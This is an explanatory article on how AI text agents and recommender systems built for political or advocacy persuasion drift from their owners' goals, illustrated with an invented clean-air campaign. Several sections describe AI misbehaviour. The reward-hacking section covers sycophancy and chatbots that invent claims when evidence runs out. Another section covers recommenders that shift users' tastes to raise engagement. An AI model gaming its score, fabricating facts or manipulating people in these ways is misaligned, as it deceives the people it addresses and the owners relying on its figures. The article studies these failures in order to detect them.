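# When AI systems optimised for persuasion or targeting drift from their designers' goals, and how to detect it

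## What a persuasion system optimises, and where its aim can part from its owner's

A persuasion system is software that helps an organisation change what people believe or do. Campaigns, charities, companies and public bodies run such systems. Older systems rank names on a contact list or compare two versions of an email. Newer ones contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, which can write the message and then continue the conversation. Software cannot act directly on the organisation's purpose, so somebody has to give it a quantity to raise, such as replies, donations or a rating of support. That quantity can rise without advancing the purpose, and some tactics that raise it harm the purpose.

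The AI text-message agents of the 2026 US midterm elections are a useful case study because a single product is involved in every stage of the work. Convos, one vendor in this young market, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, according to KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, and by the summer it had reached about half that number. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a rival vendor, Daisychain.

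### Four decisions

A person or a program must first decide whom to contact. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in spring 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos agent to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, by targeting voters the group considered undecided. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to the group's own figures, reported in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

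A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient answers. The campaign supplies the material the AI may draw on, which can include the candidate's website, speeches and press releases. Tom Carroll of Convos told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that his agent will discuss only this material. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that tailors such agents, has a second bot check each answer before it goes out. A test of an earlier product, an AI phone caller named Ashley used by a Pennsylvania candidate, shows why vendors take these precautions. Ashley answered accurately about the candidate's positions but gave false information when the conversation moved off topic (Swenson, 2023, *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*).

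A campaign's contact list does not alone determine who sees its message. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* mentions that Apple and other companies now offer filters that can move political texts out of the main inbox, and on social media the platform's own software picks the viewers. With text agents, the largest loss comes from recipients who don't engage. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, roughly 1.7%, had a back-and-forth conversation with his agent. The agent had a chance to persuade only those people, and people who choose to chat with a campaign's bot may differ a good deal from those who ignore it.

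Last, the campaign needs a measure of success. As a conversation goes on, Convos rates the person from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone fully on board and ready to work for the campaign. The campaign receives the score and can use it to decide whom to pursue. Vendors also often cite replies and hours of conversation, but these figures need careful reading. Marty Santalucia of Vector told KIOS that about 5–10% of people respond to texts, yet in the same interview he said the firm had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from two and a half million messages, which is about 1%. Both can be true if many replies never become conversations, or if the firm texts the same person several times. A client who pays for "engagement" should ask whether that means replies or conversations.

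None of these counts measures whether the text changed anything. Finding that out requires comparing recipients with similar people who got no text. The effect can be small. Campaign texts in the 2018 midterms raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*.

The four decisions also influence one another. In June 2026 Subtext (2026) announced a candidate-texting product built with another vendor, aKillion. The trade publication CMOtech reports that the system adds each exchange to an individual voter file, which campaigns can use to build their next audiences. Convos passes on the most common questions and frustrations, as Carroll explained in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A wrong score in June can therefore lead a campaign not to contact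 a voter in October, but the owner still chooses how to use the score. Parsi phoned the voters whom the tool had ranked as strongly disagreeing with him, which is nearly the opposite of the score's intended use.

### Goal, objective, proxy and drift

The *advocacy goal* is the outcome the system's owner ultimately wants. The *objective* is the quantity the builders set the system to increase. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Most objectives in this field are proxies, because phone data can't directly measure informed conviction. *Drift* is a growing gap between what the system does and what its owner intended, while the figures for the objective still look good.

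The Convos score is a proxy for support. CBS News describes it as information for the campaign and does not suggest that Convos trains its agent to raise it. The score would become an objective if a campaign manager started keeping the scripts that produced high scores and dropping the others.

The following example and its figures are invented. A clean-air group in a mid-sized town wants a local measure to keep the most polluting vehicles away from schools. It has phone numbers for 20,000 residents and deploys a text agent of the 2026 type, with an approved briefing, a second bot to check answers and a support score from 0 to 100. The group's advocacy goal is lasting, informed support, meaning that residents know what the measure would do and what it would cost them, and still favour it a year later. The agent's objective is the average score at the end of a conversation.

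| Decision | What the clean-air group intends | What its system acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to contact | Residents who are unsure or know little about the measure | Earlier scores, which favour people who already agree |
| What to say | A fair account, costs included | The script with the highest average score |
| Who finally sees it | A cross-section of the town | Phones that let the text through, and people who answer |
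| What counts as success | Informed support that lasts a year | The score when the chat ends |

Suppose the group tries three scripts. The first answers directly when a resident asks about cost, and some residents then become less supportive of the measure. The second avoids the question with a true remark about children's lungs, and it scores better. The third scores best, and it promises that the measure will halve asthma admissions, a figure that isn't in the briefing. The checking bot should stop the third script, but it has no reason to stop the second, because every sentence in it is accurate. Yet a resident who learns of the cost from the first penalty notice is unlikely to remain a supporter. Checking facts protects only part of the advocacy goal, so the group has to protect the rest by other means.

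### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is much older than language models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. Goodhart's own claim was narrower than the usual version. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

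A persuasion system's aim can diverge from its owner's in several ways, and the remedies differ. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect is plain noise. Write the measured score M as the true level of support G plus a random error. Anyone who picks out high values of M picks out high values of G and also lucky errors. If true support in the town averages 50, and the errors vary as widely as the support does (both following a bell curve), then the best estimate for a resident who scores 80 is

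50 + ½ × (80 − 50) = 65.

Half of the apparent enthusiasm is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone, and treats it as the easiest form to deal with because the score can be discounted in this way. Discounting corrects the estimate but leaves the proxy inexact, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is also fairly mild, because residents who score 80 are still more supportive than average.

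The extremal effect is worse. A relationship that held over the ordinary range can fail at extremes where nobody has tested it. The clean-air group may have checked its scores against a survey of people who had exchanged five or six texts. If its agent keeps residents talking for an hour, it is scoring conversations unlike any in the survey, and a warm reply may mean only that someone is lonely or wants the conversation to end.

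Causal failures come from the owner's intervention. If the score rises whenever a resident types "yes", a script that asks questions residents will readily say yes to will raise the score without changing their opinions. Something similar may have happened to political texting as a whole. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital tools, told KIOS that texting worked until overuse spoiled it. Each campaign counted its own replies, but none counted how much its texts irritated people whom the next campaign would contact.

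In the adversarial case, another party manipulates the measure to serve its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. If the clean-air group pays a vendor for each high-scoring conversation, the vendor could similarly increase its pay by sending the agent to members of the local cycling club, whose conversations are likely to score high.

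Turning a measure into a target does not always spoil it, despite the popular adage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large mismatches occur. If large mismatches are very rare, extreme scores still give some information about the goal. If they are less rare, a hard enough search for high scores will find mostly mismatches. A good average match between score and survey therefore offers the clean-air group limited reassurance. The group should read the conversations in which the two differ most, because a system optimised hard for the score will produce more of them.

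Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these effects grow with the optimisation power applied to the proxy, which is why they consider AI an especially critical field. A volunteer with a clipboard might try three openings in an afternoon, whereas a text agent can try variations across thousands of conversations in a day.

### Reward hacking

In machine learning, the same problem is called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it try outputs and adjusting it towards those that earn a higher reward, a score the trainers have chosen. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward or the task description, so that the reward rises but the intended task isn't done. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well. If flattery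 scored well, the model learns to flatter more.

With language models, the flaw often lies in human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and fabricated reasoning among the common forms. The 2025 survey cites a finding that models trained on human approval can become more convincing, so that evaluators accept their wrong answers more often. This is an unwanted side effect in an ordinary assistant, but a persuasion system is built to convince, and a reviewer who checks only whether a message does so cannot tell a sound argument from a hack. Experiments with persuasive chatbots have found that accuracy falls as the persuasion gets stronger. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a bot that runs out of accurate evidence starts making up claims.

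A system's aim can part from its owner's even if the owner trains nothing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes training from deployment, where a finished model may exploit a flaw in its instructions, and counts sycophancy as a well-documented instance. An instruction to the agent such as "end every chat with the highest support score you can" would invite that behaviour. The clean-air group's staff also apply selection pressure by hand when they compare scripts each Friday and keep the winner, even though no model is learning.

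### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

In this literature, persuasion is usually a neutral term for any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) divides it by method into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), builds on that division. It describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and rational persuasion as influence with an open aim that succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

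Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion differs from both because it uses force to change a person's options. The clean-air group's agent is using rational persuasion if it sends the readings from the monitor outside the school and makes plain whose side it is on. It manipulates a frightened parent if it returns to her fears each time she asks about cost, even if everything it says is true. Inventing a deadline for registering support would be deception. To coerce residents, the group would need power over them, for example through a friendly official who withholds parking permits from people who decline to sign.

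The word "deliberate" is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can easily establish what, if anything, it intends. Auditors can more practically look for fabrication, meaning a factual claim with no basis in the evidence the system was given, by comparing the transcript with the briefing.

Manipulation is harder to judge when the statements used are true. Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, a technique that depends on long, sympathetic listening. Santalucia described to CBS News a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the agent about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never shared with anyone. The agent had introduced itself as a digital assistant at the start, and the account describes no false statement by it. A transcript can't fully show whether the exchange left her better able to judge the campaign's case or merely fonder of the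 listener. Reasonable reviewers will disagree about such cases, so it helps if the owner decides beforehand which ones count as manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's deliberation. It does outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is against the person's interests. Some laws are based mainly on outcomes. For example, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An owner who applied the same test would pass an agent that tried to frighten every parent in town but failed.

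### Drift, error and misuse

A false or manipulative message can result from misuse, error or drift. In 2024, New Hampshire residents received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's Democratic primary. This was deliberate misuse. The technology did what the people behind the calls wanted, and because they intended the harm, a better choice of objective would not have helped. Ashley's off-topic falsehoods look more like ordinary error. In drift, faults accumulate where they raise the system's score, and the owner sees good results without having asked for the faults.

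The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues illustrate this contrast. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and instructed it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. The first condition resembles misuse, while any manipulation in the second is much closer to what a well-meaning owner might get. The match is imperfect because the clean-air group has no reason to hide its aim.

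Drift can become misuse without any change in the software. Suppose the group's director learns in week three that the agent is promising to halve asthma admissions, looks at the scores and lets it run. From then on, the false claim is the director's policy. An outsider who sees only the messages cannot distinguish the drift in week two from the misuse in week four, because the difference is in what the owner asked for and what the owner did on finding out. A written statement of the advocacy goal, dated before the first text goes out, would therefore help protect both the group and the residents.

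## Choosing the measure of success

A text agent produces figures within seconds, but the clean-air group wants residents to understand the vehicle restriction and still favour it a year from now. Any objective the group picks will be a compromise between how closely a figure tracks that goal and how soon it is available. Many owners never choose an objective and use whatever the vendor's dashboard displays.

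### What the usual measures capture

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | When it arrives | How a system could raise it without serving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and opens | Curiosity about a link or subject line | What the person thought after reading | Seconds to hours | Alarming or misleading subject lines |
| Replies | Willingness to respond at all | Direction, since "stop" is also a reply | Minutes to days | Provocation |
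| Length of conversation | Time and attention | Whether the talk changed a view | End of the chat | Flattery, small talk, withheld answers |
| Signatures | A named act at little cost | Whether the signer understood the text | Same day to weeks | Vague wording, or asking only the converted |
| Donations | An act at real cost | Supporters with no money, and gifts made by mistake | Same day, with refunds weeks later | Pre-ticked boxes, false deadlines |
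| Stated attitude | The opinion itself | Politeness, and whether the view lasts | End of the chat, or at a survey | Leading questions, good timing |
| Later behaviour | Often the thing the owner wants, such as a vote | The reasons behind it | Weeks to years | Pressure, or picking people who would have acted anyway |

Measures lower in the table are closer to what most owners want, but the outcomes they track take longer to appear and happen less often. Rarity is as much a problem as delay, because if only twelve people donate, nobody can tell whether the script worked or the result was chance.

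It is easy to read too much into the length of a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet the conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. The researchers took this as a sign of engagement. To measure whether the conversations had persuaded anyone, they compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

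Stated attitude is the quick measure closest to the clean-air group's goal, but the published figures come from conditions more favourable to persuasion than contacting residents by phone. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion force people to see the message and don't examine whether they consider such outreach legitimate. A resident can block the number, and may think less of a group that sends a bot to talk about children's health. The support score misses both reactions, because people who block the number have no score and the agent has no reason to ask the others what they think of bots.

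Signatures, donations and later behaviour have the advantage of requiring people to act. However, the organisation usually designs the form they use, and a confusing form can lead people to sign or donate in ways nobody intended. Records of behaviour also contain less information than they appear to. US voter files, for example, show whether a person voted but not for whom. In the clean-air group's town, the equivalent of voting might be attending a council consultation months later. A few dozen people will attend, and many of them would have gone without receiving a text.

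### Noise: the winning script is mostly lucky

Suppose the group widens its Friday comparison from three scripts to twenty and keeps the one with the highest average support score. Write T for a script's true effect, in points above or below the average script, and E for the error in measuring it. The group sees only M = T + E. Assume that both follow a bell curve and are independent, that true effects have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1 point, and that the errors have one of 2 points. Variances add, so the measured results spread out by

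√(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 points.

The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The winning script will therefore appear to be ahead by about

1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 4.2 points.

True differences account for only a fifth of the measured variance (1² out of 1² + 2²), so the best estimate of the winner's real advantage is a fifth of its apparent advantage, or about 0.8 points. This is the regressional effect from Goodhart's law again, with more noise and a deliberate search for the most extreme result.

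Testing more scripts exaggerates the winner's lead further. With 200 scripts, the expected maximum is about 2.75 standard deviations, so the winner seems 6.1 points ahead but is really 1.2 ahead. The real gain has grown by 0.4 points and the exaggeration by about 1.6. A language model can write 200 scripts in an afternoon, so testing that many is very tempting.

An error of 2 points is also optimistic for a small organisation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, the clean-air group would need about 200 scored conversations per script, or 4,000 in all, to get an error that small. At the West Virginia candidate's conversation rate of 1.7%, texting all 20,000 residents would produce roughly 350 conversations, or 17 per script, and the error would be nearly 7 points. The winning script would then appear almost 13 points better than average but actually be about 0.3 points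 better. If that script is the one with the invented asthma figure, the group would be adopting a false claim for almost no improvement.

The remedy is to choose the winner using one set of people and measure its effect on another. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a version called experiment splitting in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a summary of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Analysts randomly divide each experiment into parts, which share the same true effect but have independent errors. If the clean-air group picks its winner on one half and measures the result on the other, the estimate no longer includes the part of the lead that was due to luck.

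Checking a second measure on the same conversations gives much weaker protection. A batch of unusually friendly residents will raise the score, the replies and the signatures together. Sigerson and colleagues note that when analysts shuffle the treatment labels, so that no true effect can exist, the measures are still strongly related across these sham experiments.

### Selection: a better rate with fewer agreements

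The next failure needs no noise at all. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 conversations and 300 residents end by agreeing to support the restriction, a rate of 30%. Someone then notices that 400 of the residents were sceptics from the start, and the system stops talking to them. Twenty of those sceptics would have agreed. The new rate is

(300 − 20) / (1,000 − 400) = 280 / 600 ≈ 47%.

The rate has risen by 17 points, but no message has improved and the restriction has 20 fewer supporters. Only 5% of the sceptics would have agreed, so removing them was bound to raise the rate.

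Dropping sceptics can still be a sensible decision. Each of their agreements took 20 conversations, against about two for everyone else, and a group with a fixed budget might use the time to reach new residents. That would be a decision about coverage, which the group should make openly and justify by the total number of agreements, not by the 47%. It also doesn't fit this group's goal very well, because the group wants support that holds up when people ask about the cost of the restriction, and sceptics are the residents most likely to ask.

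The group being counted can change even if nobody removes names from a list. If the dashboard counts only "completed" conversations, an agent can raise its rate by answering hostile residents so unhelpfully that they leave. Ordinary testing has a milder version of the same bias. Sigerson and colleagues report that short experiments oversample a platform's most active users and can miss those who don't visit during the test. Similarly, a weekend texting trial will get replies mainly from people who answer texts at weekends.

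The simplest protection is to keep the denominator fixed. If the group divides agreements by the 1,000 residents it originally set out to reach, the change lowers the rate from 30% to 28%, so the apparent success was a small loss.

### Changing the person instead of serving them

A system that can change what people want can raise its satisfaction score without giving them what they originally wanted. Satisfaction scores seem safer than click counts because people judge the results themselves, but relying on them means assuming that people want the same things at the end as at the beginning.

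*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or post a person sees next, using simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. Each taste was a direction on a circle. Users were more predictable in some regions of the circle than in others, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them towards the more predictable regions. One recommender was myopic, meaning that it optimised only for engagement in the next step. Another used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over the long run.

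The researchers then evaluated each recommender's results in three ways: by the tastes users had at each moment, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. The random recommender was a rough substitute for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by starting tastes | Value by undirected tastes |
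|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An owner who saw only the first column would choose plain RL. Judged by the users' starting tastes, however, its selections had slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, though a commercial owner might disagree. Some of the improvement was also built in, because the researchers trained the penalised system on the same three quantities they used to judge it.

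The experiment shows that the incentive can operate, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewarded influencing them. When the researchers replaced perfect knowledge of the users with a model learned from past choices, the estimates overstated the unpenalised system's combined score (8.91, against a true figure of 6.33), although the penalised system still did much better.

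*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains when a system benefits from such influence. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current judgement, but it also turns him into a believer, who then gives each further one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Its satisfaction figures will look excellent from then on.

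Shortening the system's horizon would protect Bob but can harm other people. In the paper's clickbait example, a sensational headline gives a user more immediate reward but erodes their trust, and only a system with a longer horizon has reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight possible objectives. Judging outcomes by the person's final view lets the system shape that view. Judging them by the initial view can lock people into opinions they would otherwise have outgrown. The most cautious objective permits only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction, which in cases like Bob's means the system can do nothing. The authors conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

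The problem is even harder for a persuasion system, because its purpose is to change minds and a penalty on all change would prevent it from doing so. The clean-air group can still specify which changes it wants. It wants residents to revise their beliefs about the restriction, but it does not want a resident who first asked about the cost to end up caring mainly about pleasing a friendly correspondent. Either change could raise a satisfaction score, and developers who train language models on user approval face a similar problem. A practical test, less strict than the cautious objective it borrows from, is to ask residents at the start what they need to know before deciding and check later whether they learned it.

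### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

The clean-air group can't wait a year to choose between scripts, so it needs an earlier measure. Statisticians call an early outcome that replaces a late one a surrogate. A surrogate index combines several early outcomes and background facts into one prediction of the late outcome. The group's index might be the predicted chance that a resident will favour the restriction in a year, given their support score, whether they asked about cost, and their age. The group would estimate a script's long-term effect by comparing the average prediction for residents who got the script with the average for those who didn't.

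*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions under which this works. First, the people who receive each script must be comparable, which random assignment takes care of. Second, the script's entire effect on the late outcome must pass through the early outcomes the group measured, so that once those and the background facts are known, knowing which script a person received doesn't improve the prediction. Third, the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the new experiment as in the older data used for the prediction.

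An invented example shows how much depends on the last two. Suppose that in an earlier campaign 60% of residents who typed "yes" during the chat still supported the cause a year later, against 20% of the rest. The old script gets a "yes" from 30% of residents, so the index predicts long-term support of

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%.

A new script gets a "yes" from 50%, and the index rises to 40%. But suppose the new script wins the additional yeses by asking again and again until people give in. Those residents are no more likely than before to support the restriction in a year, and the nagging also puts off some of the original supporters, whose rate falls from 60% to 50%. True support is then

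0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 29%.

The index predicted a gain of 8 points, but the actual result in the town was a loss of 3. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another cause, an unmeasured trait that drives both outcomes. For example, residents with plenty of free time may chat longer and also attend consultations, but getting busy residents to chat longer won't make them attend.

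Experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that later results rarely reverse early ones outright. They cite a review of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases, and a Microsoft team that could not find one experiment with significant results in opposite directions. This is reassuring, but two months is short for a group that cares about effects over a year, most workshop participants worked for the platforms, and Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

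The exceptions also matter for persuasion, because one of the three types of change that the workshop associated with reversals was a change to the quality or relevance of content. When Facebook removed several quality filters for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by the three-month mark it had recovered and was higher than the comparison group's. Replacing a straight answer in a script with an emotional appeal is a change of this type, so the clean-air group should not assume that the 95% applies to its own case.

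Optimising for a surrogate can stop it from predicting the outcome it used to predict. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming", and it is the causal form of Goodhart's law. They give the example of a platform where activity at 7 days had predicted activity at 60 days. If a team sends every user a notification every seventh day, activity at 7 days will rise but will no longer predict activity at 60 days.

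Surrogate indices can still be worth using. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target. A policy built directly on one to six months of revenue did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. By contrast, after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates of the average effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the study behind the Netflix figure, likewise concludes that the benefit of faster testing can outweigh the loss in reliability, under what it calls relatively reasonable assumptions. Both results concern revenue or viewing, which companies record for everyone, whereas nobody automatically records a town's informed support.

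Sigerson and colleagues add that the short-run version of the outcome itself is often hard to beat, so the clean-air group might do better to ask about informed support after two weeks than to build an elaborate index from replies and chat lengths. They also point out that no organisation can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. The clean-air group would learn more about its score by following one group of residents for the full year than by running another twenty script tests.

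### Money as the measure: two fundraising cases

Political fundraising in the United States has real examples of what happens when organisations optimise hard for a simple measure. People designed the tactics in these examples and did not need AI to do so.

During the 2020 campaign, several Republican candidates' donation pages had a pre-ticked box that turned a single donation into a recurring one. In September and October, some campaigns changed the interval from monthly to weekly. Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023), in *Dark defaults*, used the staggered timing of that change to estimate its effect. Among the 20 campaigns with the most donations, they compared how giving changed in eight that added the weekly box and eight that did not. The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the change to 10.1% in the week after. The researchers attribute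 $43.5 million to the weekly box, or 10.6% of what the eight campaigns that added it raised afterwards.

By the usual measure this was a success, but it is hard to know how many donors meant to give weekly. Posner and colleagues had no contact with donors, so they had to infer intention from refunds. The box led to an additional $2.9 million in refunds of weekly donations and had no detectable effect on refunds of other gifts, which suggests that some people had given by accident. It also affected small and first-time donors most. In a pilot laboratory test with a similar box, about half the participants did not notice it.

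Yet the $2.9 million in refunds is less than 7% of the $43.5 million in new donations. An analyst who used refunds as the check on donations could have concluded that donors intended to give 93% of the new money. Posner and colleagues suggest that the share is small because some donors did intend to give weekly, or because some who gave by mistake never found out or never asked for their money back. Refund data can't distinguish between these explanations. A complaint-based check covers only people who notice the problem and act, and the tactic worked best on donors with little experience of such pages.

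The raw totals are much larger but harder to interpret. Donald Trump's political operation and the Republican National Committee refunded $122 million, over 10% of what they raised in 2020 through WinRed, the Republican donation platform, according to New York Times figures in ABC 17 News' *Trump 2020 campaign refunds millions to donors after using aggressive fundraising tactic*. Joe Biden's committees refunded a little over 2% of what they raised online through ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, or $21 million according to Fox News' *Trump campaign and allies refund $122M to WinRed donors*. The Trump operation made more than 530,000 refunds, worth $64.3 million, in the last two and a half months of 2020, and another $12.8 million in refunds followed in 2021. Election Law Blog's *Must-read Shane Goldmacher NYT piece* quotes a 78-year-old Californian who complained after a $990 donation recurred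 seven times.

Campaigns also refund gifts for ordinary reasons, such as a donor exceeding the legal limit, so these totals do not measure the effect of the boxes. In the newspaper's report, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, WinRed's president said that every donor received at least one email before a repeat payment and that Democrats had used recurring programmes too. EFF's *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021) found a pre-selected monthly option on the Democratic congressional committee's site, though the wording was larger and much clearer than on its Republican counterpart's. The bipartisan Federal Election Commission unanimously recommended that Congress ban pre-ticked donation boxes.

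Email shows the same pressure on a measure that is much easier to collect, whether people open the message. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analyses more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 election cycle, looking for six tactics that get people to open a message. Three of them deceive, for instance by filling in the "from" field so the email looks like part of an existing conversation, and the median sender used these 5% of the time. The other three, such as sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or apply pressure without outright deception, and the median sender used those 37% of the time.

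By collecting emails at different locations, the researchers also found that senders refine these tactics through A/B testing, a routine method in which random groups receive different versions and the sender keeps the more successful one. The clean-air group's Friday comparison works in the same way. Few senders would list these tactics among their goals. The study does not establish that testing caused the clickbait, since a campaign could write such subject lines without any data.

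### Writing the objective down

The clean-air group can deal with most of these problems by expanding the dated statement of its goal into a full page.

1. **State the goal so that someone could find it false.** "Raise awareness" won't do. The group might write: "A year from now, more residents favour the restriction than would have without our campaign, and those who favour it can say roughly what it will cost them."

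2. **Define the proxy exactly, including its denominator and its date.** For example: "The average answer, two weeks after first contact, to one fixed question about the restriction, among a random sample of all the residents we set out to reach." This costs more than the agent's own support score, because someone has to run a follow-up survey. If the group can only afford the score, it should say so here and count residents who dropped out as well as those who finished.

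3. **List the ways in which the proxy could rise while the goal stood still.** Staff can go through the failures above and ask how each would look in their own system. A script might win by luck, so no script becomes standard until it has been ahead again with new residents. The agent might shed sceptics, so the weekly report gives the number of agreements beside the rate. It might avoid the subject of cost, which no figure on the dashboard would reveal, and that gap determines what the second measure has to cover.

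4. **Choose a second measure and keep it away from the system.** The group could ask a random sample of residents, including those who never replied, what the restriction would cost them and whether they felt pressed. Random sampling matters because of the refund problem: people who don't notice that something went wrong will not complain about it. Nobody should train the agent on the answers or use them to pick the weekly winner, since the second measure would then become part of the objective and lose its value as a check.

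The group should work out in advance how small a change the surveys in the fourth step can detect. If 400 residents answer each survey, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is about 7 percentage points. A fall in understanding from 60% to 50% would show up, but a fall to 57% would probably be indistinguishable from chance. With a smaller budget, the group would do better to run one properly sized survey halfway through the campaign than a small one every month, and to have someone read a random sample of the conversations in between.

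## Choosing whom to contact

The clean-air group has chosen a measure and must now decide which residents to text. An AI agent's texts cost little money, but every unwanted one uses up some goodwill. Many campaigns and companies rank people by a response score, a prediction of how likely each person is to support, click, reply or give. Ranking by an accurate score can still put the wrong people first, because the score doesn't separate the effect of a text from what would have happened anyway.

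### Response scores and uplift

Uplift is the expected outcome with contact minus the expected outcome without it, for people with given traits. In symbols,

uplift(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Y(1) is a person's outcome if contacted, Y(0) is the same person's outcome if not, X stands for traits such as age or district, and E means the average. If the outcome is whether a resident supports the vehicle restriction, there are four types of resident.

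| Type | If left alone | If contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by contact | Does not support | Supports |
| Supportive anyway | Supports | Supports |
| Opposed anyway | Does not support | Does not support |
| Driven away | Supports | Does not support |

A response score lumps together the people whom contact moves and those who were supportive anyway, since both end up as supporters.

The group can't tell which of these types a resident is, because it either texts her or leaves her alone and never sees the other outcome. Even with thousands of residents, an experiment measures only the share moved minus the share driven away. An uplift of 4 points may mean that contact moved 4% of people and drove nobody away, or moved 10% and drove away 6%.

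Suppose the town has three segments: people who signed an earlier petition (A), people who have barely heard of the restriction (B), and drivers of older vehicles who are unsure about it (C). The figures are invented.

| Segment | Support without contact | Support with contact | Uplift | Change in supporters per 10,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 71% | +1 point | +100 |
| B | 30% | 34% | +4 points | +400 |
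| C | 45% | 43% | −2 points | −200 |

Targeting by response score means choosing segment A, where 71% of the people contacted end up as supporters. The dashboard would show 7,100 supporters per 10,000 contacts, but the texts produced only 100 of them. Many campaigners would instead target undecided voters, as Defend Our Courts did in Wisconsin, which here means choosing segment C, where support is closest to an even split. The dashboard would still show 4,300 supporters, but not that the texts had lost the group 200 supporters.

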